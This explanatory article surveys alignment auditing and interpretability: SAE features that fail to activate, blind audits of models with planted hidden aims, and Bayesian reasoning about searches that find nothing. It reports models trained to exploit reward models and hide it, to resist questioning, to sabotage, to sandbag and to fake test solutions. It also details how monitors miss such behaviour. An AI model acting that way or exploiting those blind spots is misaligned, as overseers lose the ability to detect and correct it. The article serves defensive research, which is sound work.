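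Two on/off features have only four possible patterns, so it isn't surprising that they confuse some of the 96 cases. With many features, almost every case has its own pattern, and the best possible rule can just memorise the right choice for each, which tells an inspector little about new cases. Li and Shen also compare the features with the full facts of each case, not with the model's activations, so they can't tell whether the model, the SAE or the selection of features lost the information. To find out, an inspector would have to repeat the calculation at each stage. Their method does establish whether any rule could have made the right choices in these cases from these features.

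### A matching direction that never activates

Researchers often count a concept as found by an SAE if one of the SAE's features has a direction close enough to the concept's. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that such a feature may never activate when the concept is present.

Bal trained a toy model to store 32 artificial features in activations of eight numbers. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained two SAEs on these activations, a good one that used four features per sample and a poor one that used 13. For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, presented the true feature by itself 500 times, and checked whether the SAE feature activated.

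In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never activated, compared with 2 of the 22 in the good one. Most of those 17 can't have passed the standard test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes them as having done so. SAEs with the poor one's settings had a match that close for only about 11% of the true features on average. When Bal repeated the experiment under stricter controls, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed the test, and 3 of those never activated. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 never activated. Among matches that pass the test, the share that never activate is therefore closer to 17% than to 77% for the poor SAE, and about 9% for the good one.

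These failures occurred even though the directions matched almost perfectly. The two in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999, ignoring sign. They happened because the toy model had stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair, pointing toward one member. When the other member is present, the encoder's result is negative and ReLU turns it into zero, so the SAE feature does not activate.

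Steering still works on these features because it uses their directions and bypasses the encoder. When Bal added the silent feature's direction with a negative sign, the toy model's output for the missing concept rose sharply and very little else changed. An inspector could therefore have a feature that precisely controls a behaviour but gives no warning of it.

This is why monitoring and steering need separate tests. A monitor depends on the encoder, so testing it means measuring how often the feature activates when the concern is present and when it is absent. Steering depends on the direction, so testing it means measuring how the model's behaviour changes when someone adds or removes that direction. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence that certain features can affect how the model behaves in tests, but they don't establish that a monitor using those features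 would detect every case in which the model recognised a test. A feature may also activate reliably without influencing what the model does.

The toy models are far simpler than a language model, so their exact rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for real SAEs. Bal also ran a small check on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and glassblowing, with eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven features never activated on its concept. Seven features are too few to give a useful rate. A feature that activated on 20% of suitable prompts would also have about a 17% chance of not activating on any of the eight.

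A silent feature can sometimes be repaired without a new dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) investigates whether SAEs fail on unfamiliar combinations of concepts because of their directions or their encoders. One test keeps an SAE's learned directions but replaces its encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths on each example. If detection improves, the directions were good enough and the encoder was the problem.

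### Concerns that nobody has labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept most of the negative results but think they concern the wrong use of SAEs. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, someone named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect it or to steer with it. SAEs have done better at finding concepts that nobody had named in advance. For example, researchers used them to find out what makes people click on news headlines, without a list of candidates. Another group found that after a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word.

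They add that an unreliable feature does less damage in this kind of work, because once it has suggested a concept, people can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the feature. A "rabbit" feature that misses half of all rabbits can still lead someone to suspect that the model plans its rhymes.

This is a good reason to keep SAEs for exploration, and it fits with the DeepMind team's experience of using a question-mark feature to help clean their data. It is less reassuring for an inspector worried about missing a concerning pattern, because a feature that is absent or doesn't activate gives the inspector nothing to check.

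The test with labelled examples can't fill this gap. To run it, someone has to name the concern, collect cases of it, and label them correctly, which nobody yet knows how to do for a model's own lies. Where good examples exist, a probe on the activations will usually be a better monitor than the chosen features. The main reason to test the features anyway is to find out how well people choose them, in the hope that they choose about as well without examples. But people pick test cases from concerns they already understand, and the right features are probably easiest to recognise for those concerns.

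## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

Testing features on labelled examples measures how well they detect a concern that the inspectors can already name. A blind audit tests whether inspectors can find a concern without being told what it is. One team trains a hidden aim or habit into a model, and a second team tries to find it. If auditors succeed in 20 of 50 such audits, their method seems to find about 40% of behaviours like these. Such audits are the closest researchers have come to measuring coverage, but the figure applies to a real model only if the planted behaviours resemble the ones that arise by accident.

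### A model that exploits its reward model

The best-studied example comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows users don't want that.

The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this paper lists 52 biases that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases in conversation and to hide that it was doing so. They held back the other five as a test,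 and the model acted on those too, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models as well as a set of separate habits.

An auditor can notice a model's habit without discovering the aim behind it. For example, someone who asks for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate in it can tell that this is odd, but not why the model did it.

Four human teams audited the model. Two could use SAE features and quickly found some connected with reward-model bias, which led them to the hidden aim. The third had no SAE but could search the training data and sample from the model without restrictions. It found the aim by writing the start of the model's reply, as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention, and letting the model continue. The fourth had only an ordinary customer's access and did not find the aim.

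It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but they all searched the same model, and with a different model all four might have failed or all four might have succeeded. Once the answer was known, the researchers compared eight techniques and found that SAE features and searches of the training data worked best, although keyword searches of the data required some idea of what to look for.

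The features were also unusually easy to find. Later work at Anthropic found that features for reward-model bias were active throughout the model's replies, whatever the subject. This helps an auditor who reads the most active features. But in one of their searches, Templeton and colleagues discarded every feature that was also active on a harmless question about the weather. An auditor who did the same might have discarded the bias features.

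### Automated auditors

A person can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know which behaviour was planted. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced human auditors with agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Each run starts with no memory of the others, so researchers can repeat the same audit with and without a given tool.

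Their investigator agent could chat with the reward-bias model, search its training data and read its SAE features. It found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this model while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than on an unfamiliar one. Another agent, which searched for bad behaviour of any kind, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

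Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the investigator agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. They worry that the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and that it may fail for concepts that are rare in its training text or that a model works out by combining many documents.

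Both worries also apply to the human teams, because their SAE was trained on the invented documents. A company that audits its own model does have the training data and can train an SAE on all of it, but a real hidden aim might not be described in any document.

Some evidence suggests that a general SAE can pick up such an aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model to resist questioning. It then almost never acknowledged the aim, even when the questioner already knew about it. Two methods that had sometimes revealed the original model's biases also failed: having the model write the user's next message, which had worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about "the assistant", which had worked in 11.4%.

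The researchers then used a public SAE that had never been trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation at the token marking the assistant's turn, across all prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active on tokens where the model exploited a bias, for example when it put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film. It was also active on the invented documents.

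In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text, and sometimes to text about machine learning. Someone labelling it from those examples would probably have written something like "scientific and technical content", and few people would have investigated it further when searching for hidden aims. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that had not been told.

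### The same model with an NLA

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit of the Claude model with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. They trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented documents. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate.

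Agents with an NLA found this root cause even without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, ran the NLA over the reply and read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any version of the audit. They gave the agents features for single habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. In this case the dictionary lacked the key concept, so choosing features more carefully would not have helped.

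The NLA had one advantage over the SAE in this comparison, because it began as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The advantage is legitimate, since an inspector could also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the NLA's output comes from the activations and how much from what the audited model had already learned.

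The researchers also relied on knowing the planted behaviour when they chose a layer. They took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases, but did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to choose a layer without this guidance, or train NLAs on several layers.

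The grading also involved judgement. An earlier grader had given too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so the researchers added a clause to the rubric. They adjusted the rubric until a language model's grades agreed with the grades two of the researchers had given to 22 reports, then used the rubric to grade every run. This seems fair, though a stricter standard of proof might have produced fewer wins for the NLA.

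The NLA helped agents connect habits they had already noticed to their cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Finding the cause is valuable because a single cause can explain dozens of habits. However, an agent that noticed nothing odd would have had no obvious place to apply the NLA.

Access to more training data did not always help either. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Those with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and an NLA did not improve their results.

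### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B to find out whether such results hold for other behaviours. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate replies that reveal nothing, while KTO also penalises replies that reveal the behaviour.

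The concealment training made the models confess much less often. According to the researchers' summary of the project, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before KTO and about 2% after. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by today's standards. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time, with 16 runs for each model and tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous rule, because an inspector who reported ten suspicions about a real model, nine of them false, would leave somebody with a lot of checking. The success rates for some of the tools were:

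| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the audited model to write something other than an ordinary reply, using a wide range of prompts from a second language model. None of them uses the audited model's internals. Without the second model's prompts, the same three techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than chatting with the audited model.

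On models trained with documents and SFT, the average success rate was 46.9% with the five tools that use the model's internals, compared with 40.2% for chatting alone. These tools made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and SFT, and they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on models trained with KTO. SAEs and the logit lens, which turns an activation into a list of likely next words, were of little use on any type of model.

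The type of training mattered more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. The best tool scored above 80% on both types of document-trained model but 58.0% overall, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the others. A researcher who tested an interpretability tool on only one type of model would have concluded that it helps auditors if that type was the easiest, but that it hinders them if it was the hardest.

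The poor result for SAEs partly reflects how the researchers selected features. Their tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and took the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a token at which one revealing feature appears among 49 ordinary ones. Generic prompts may also fail to trigger a conditional behaviour. One of the 14 behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find it.

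### Evidence that doesn't lead to the right conclusion

SAE features did help with some models. One model criticises AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. In the version trained with documents and SFT, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. After seeing SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

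In another case, the agent had the evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. The model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the planted behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

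Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces accurate evidence but doesn't make the auditor more successful. One cause is that agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Tools can also distract agents. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained in, and agents followed these false leads.

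Out of 64 runs, agents recognised a model that defers to mistaken users 41 times with the Petri transcripts and 17 times without them. But they recognised a model with strong views on animal welfare only 37 times with the transcripts, down from 60, apparently because they relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for themselves. The transcripts also correctly described how a third model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents misread this as sycophancy.

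A concerning pattern can therefore be missed even if the dictionary contains the right feature and someone puts it on the short list, because the person or agent reading the list still has to work out what the feature implies. It is easy to check whether a feature for programming contests fits the hypothesis of faked solutions, but much harder to come up with that hypothesis from the feature. A more capable agent or a human expert might have made the connection. This can't be determined from the AuditBench results, since the only auditor was an agent based on a small model.

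### Traces left by the planting

The most serious doubt about all these success rates is whether planted behaviours are unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted false facts, secret words and other quirks. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, before and after the planting, and calculated the average change in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

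$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbf{h}_j^{\text{after}}(x) - \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{before}}(x)\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j(x)$ is the activation at token $j$ of passage $x$. None of the passages had been chosen for any connection with the planted behaviour, but when the researchers translated these averages into words, many of the words revealed it. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

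An agent that could see these words, along with text from steering the model with $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j$, identified the general subject of the planted behaviour for 91% of the models after asking at most five questions. An agent that could only chat did so for 39% with up to 50 questions. The rates for detailed descriptions were 30% and 1%, respectively.

Minder and colleagues think this is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can predict them slightly better by always representing cake a little, even when the text is about something else. Removing this constant signal from three models made all of them worse at predicting their narrow training data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. An auditing tool could therefore do well on planted behaviours by detecting a by-product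 of narrow training that a naturally acquired aim would not leave.

Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they used equal amounts of unrelated and original text, their agents could at best name the general subject, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. But in *The Model Organism Lottery* (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy unreliable. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often, because otherwise the most obvious quirks would have seemed the easiest to read. Mixing in unrelated text made the quirk harder to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two,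 and made little difference in the other four.

Changing how the model learned the quirk had a larger effect. An investigator using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, recovered the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a developer might introduce one by accident. It was 16.3% for "student" models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's replies. The researchers found so little valid signal from SAEs that they left them out of the main comparison.

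These models have only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. But if more realistic training usually makes a behaviour harder to identify, the success rates from ordinary planted models are probably higher than audits of realistically trained models would achieve. The same concern applies to the reward-bias model, because the invented documents explicitly state the cause of its behaviour.

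Unrealistic planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule about matters such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which kept 86% of the original model's score on a test of chat quality but only 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When the researchers retrained them with a gentler method, the logit lens's ability to reveal the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that scored higher for general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

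Wang, Bau and Wallace propose repairing planted models by averaging their weights with those of the original:

$$\mathbf{W} = (1-q)\,\mathbf{W}_{\text{original}} + q\,\mathbf{W}_{\text{planted}}$$

Setting $q$ to 1 gives the model with the behaviour fully planted, and setting it to 0 gives the original model. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the model's other abilities.

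Nobody knows which training method comes closest to the way a real concern would arise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also evaluates auditing tools, says it is unclear whether the tools' benefits carry over to naturally occurring behaviours. Until someone finds out, the most sensible policy is to test each tool on many kinds of planted model and distrust a success on only one, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend.

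### Auditors who know there is something to find

In AuditBench, the agent is told to identify the planted behaviour, so it knows that there is one. It can keep searching until it finds something, with no penalty for guessing wrongly nine times. Someone inspecting a real model has to consider that nothing may be wrong. An audit can test how well inspectors handle that possibility by including some models with no planted behaviour.

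Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such an audit at Anthropic with five versions of Claude. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and left two as harmless controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by coin toss.

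He rated each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one, and each control less than 50% likely. However, one control had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the team would have investigated this further in a real audit.

Without the researcher, the automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised results across thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This is good evidence for human review, but the audit covered what the models did and wrote, not their features. Also, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and some stated in their written reasoning that they intended to sabotage Anthropic.

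Auditors did worse against models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could test the models' behaviour, study their internals or train them further, but they still could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

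Ordinary models are also useful for checking that a planted behaviour is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary version of Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more than 20 percentage points more often than the ordinary version did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, which set a lower bar, had found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more often than ordinary Llama. If a model hardly ever shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing has missed little, and counting this as a failure makes the auditing method look worse than it is.

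Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had, so an agent could also report a genuine problem and get no credit because it was not the planted one.

### Behaviours that nobody thought to plant

Audits of planted behaviours can test only for patterns that people have imagined. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench has a description of about a sentence, which the researchers needed to generate the training data and judge the agents' guesses. An auditor who knows in general what worries AI safety researchers could guess several of the behaviours without any tools. The benchmark could not include a pattern that is hard to put into words, so auditors' success rate on it gives no direct evidence of how often they would find one.

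A wider range of planted behaviours reduces this problem, and AuditBench is a clear improvement on a single model with a planted preference for chocolate. Another approach is to test a method on kinds of planting that its developers did not use. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. They also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. This makes it more plausible that they would work on an accidental behaviour, though people still have to supply the examples the adapters learn from.

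Auditing tools have also found behaviours that nobody planted. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found that Claude Opus 4 very often begins to express "spiritual bliss" in long conversations with another copy of itself. NLAs led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the faulty training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian. These discoveries are better evidence that the tools work outside artificial tests than any result from a model with planted behaviours. But nobody knows how many other unplanted behaviours the two models have, so the discoveries don't give a success rate.

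## What follows when a search finds nothing concerning

An auditor who finds a planted behaviour can confirm it with the team that planted it, but someone who searches a real model and finds nothing cannot confirm that nothing was there. Anthropic acknowledged this when it searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no feature for deception. Finding nothing is still some evidence, and its strength depends largely on how likely the search was to succeed if there had been something to find.

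### From a clean search to a probability

Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 models, 100 of which have a certain concerning pattern. Their method finds the pattern in 60% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm, so it flags 60 models. Of the 940 that look clean, 40 have the pattern, so a model that looks clean still has a 4.3% chance of having it, down from 10% before the search.

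In general, let $p$ be the probability of the concern before the search, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the method flags a model without the pattern. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

$$P(\text{concern}\mid\text{clean search}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With no false alarms, the results for a few starting points are:

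| Chance before the search | After a clean search, $r$ = 60% | After a clean search, $r$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 4.8% |

The starting probability matters a great deal, and nobody has a good way to settle it. People who disagree about it can still agree on how much the search has changed, because the formula is simpler in terms of odds. If $p'$ is the probability after a clean search, then:

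$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

The last fraction doesn't depend on $p$. With no false alarms, a clean search cuts anyone's odds that a concerning pattern is present to two fifths of their previous value if the detection rate is 60%, and to a twentieth if it is 95%.

False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the method also flagged 20% of the 900 harmless models, 720 would look clean, and the chance that a clean-looking model had the pattern would be 40 in 760, or 5.3%. A method that flagged 60% of models whether or not they had the pattern would leave the chance at 10%. AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate for harmless models, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. Inspectors can dismiss some false alarms by investigating them, but they will sometimes dismiss a real concern too, which lowers $r$.

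When inspectors search for anything concerning rather than for one named pattern, $r$ is an average over all the patterns the model might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The feature set's coverage limits $r$. If the features can reveal only 60% of the likely patterns, a search that relies on them can detect at most 60%, and it will detect fewer if people skip or misread some of the features.

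### How uncertain the detection rate is

Inspectors can estimate $r$ from audits with planted behaviours. Suppose a team finds all 20 behaviours in a set of 20. The true rate could be 100%, but a worse method could also have been lucky. If each search succeeds independently with probability $r$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $r^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that fits reasonably well with a perfect record:

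$$r_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Statisticians call this a 95% lower confidence bound. For 20 out of 20 it is about 86%, and for 60 out of 60 about 95%. If some searches failed, the calculation is longer but follows the same idea. The last column below uses the lower bound as the detection rate and assumes a 10% starting chance and no false alarms:

| Behaviours found | Lower bound on $r$ | Chance of a concern after a clean search |
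|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% | 6.3% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 1.5% |
| 60 of 60 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 332 of 332 | 99.1% | 0.1% |

The first row matches Anthropic's sabotage audit, in which a researcher recognised all three saboteurs. He also cleared both harmless models, but two correct answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The audit succeeded, but five models are far too few to estimate the error rates usefully. To bring a 10% concern down to 0.1% with this level of confidence, a developer would need the result in the last row, which is 332 different planted behaviours with no misses. Nobody has published an audit close to that.

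Counting models instead of behaviours can make the evidence look stronger than it is. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a tool succeeded on all 56 models, the lower bound on its success rate would seem to be 95%. But a tool that can find flattery in one model can probably find it in another, so the results aren't independent. Counting each behaviour once gives a lower bound of 81%.

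All these bounds also assume that the real concern resembles the planted ones. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it does, in which case the method would find it 95% of the time, and a 30% chance that it doesn't, in which case the method would find it only 20% of the time. The overall detection rate is then:

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.725$$

A search that finds nothing would lower a 10% probability of a concerning behaviour to 3.0%. If the inspectors improved the method until it never missed a planted behaviour, the probability would fall only to 2.6%, because most of the remaining risk comes from concerns of the other kind. These numbers are invented. Tests on planted behaviours can't provide the real ones, because the 70% is a guess about how well planted behaviours represent accidental ones. There is some reason to guess low, since Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks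 were much harder to identify when they were planted more realistically.

### Two tools with the same blind spot

Adding a second tool seems like a way to make up for a weak one. Suppose searches with SAE features and with an NLA each find 60% of concerns. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of concerns, and two clean results will lower the probability of a concern from 10% to 1.7%.

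Their misses may well have a common cause, however. Suppose that 30% of concerns are invisible to both tools, perhaps because both read the same layer and these concerns are readable only at another. To find 60% overall, each tool must find six sevenths of the rest. If $b$ is the share of concerns in the blind spot and $u$ is each tool's miss rate outside it, the share that both tools miss is:

$$b + (1-b)\,u^2 = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2 \approx 0.31$$

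If the tools share a blind spot, two clean results leave a 3.4% chance of a concern, compared with 4.3% after one. Adding more such tools could not bring the chance below 3.2%.

Auditors can test for this problem by running both tools on the same models with planted behaviours and counting how many behaviours both miss. With 20 behaviours, they should expect about three joint misses if the tools fail independently and about six with the blind spot described above. A difference of three would be hard to distinguish from chance, so this test too needs a large audit. It also can't reveal a blind spot for concerns that nobody has planted.

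Very different tools can miss the same pattern because people run them on the same prompts. In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Part of its evidence was that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such results depend heavily on the texts used to obtain them, and asked for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The reply doesn't show that Goodfire is wrong, but a search for concerning patterns also depends on the texts used. If no prompt makes the model use the concerning pattern, its neurons, SAE features and NLA descriptions will all fail to show it.

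A second tool adds most when it fails for different reasons than the first. This is a good reason to examine activations even with an unreliable method. A model that lies well may fool someone who only reads its answers, but that need not affect a method that reads activations. Reading the text can also catch what such a method misses. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the NLA missed suspicions that the model had written down, which anyone could have found in the transcript.

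### How METR and Anthropic weigh such evidence

AI companies already have to combine evidence of this kind. The reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has roughly the structure of the formula above. One of its claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, where misalignment means having aims or habits that the developers did not intend. Three of the supporting claims correspond to $p$, because they concern what to expect before looking at the models. They draw on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to cause problems, and the way the company trained these models. The fourth is that such misalignment is unlikely given the results of the company's alignment assessment, which corresponds to the clean search.

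None of the four claims supports more than "unlikely" by itself, and two support only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion must come from combining them, so it depends on how independent they are. Experience with earlier models is probably reassuring partly because similar assessments found nothing severe in them. If those assessments consistently miss some kind of problem, the first and fourth claims could both be wrong for the same reason.

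Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Either would mean that the true detection rate is lower than it seems.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led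 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

To doubt that Anthropic would detect a higher risk is to doubt $r$ for the whole report. If Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its conclusion provides little evidence that this one is safe.

An argument from limited capabilities avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the model is misaligned. The chance of a catastrophe is at most the chance that a model is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model could cause one. If a clean search leaves a 4.3% chance of misalignment and a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is about 0.04%. If a later model would have a 50% chance, the same clean search leaves a risk of about 2%. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even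 if inspections remain equally good.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, giving weight to the weeks people had used the model without a major incident, but considered several of the report's supporting claims weak. Those weeks of use were also a kind of search that found nothing concerning. Frequent sabotage of users' work would probably have been exposed, because a great many people could have noticed it. The same use is much weaker evidence that the model would not cause harm when it had a rare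 opportunity.

### Monitors that run in ordinary use

If a search before release finds nothing concerning, a company can still monitor the model's activations while people use it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to safety research that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

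A weak monitor can still be useful if the model gives it many chances. If a model hides evidence on 50 occasions and the monitor detects each one independently with a probability of only 10%, the chance that it detects at least one is:

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

This holds only if the detections are independent. If the monitor misses the behaviour because it reads the wrong layer, it will miss all 50. If the concern is a single act with severe consequences, the relevant figure is the 10%.

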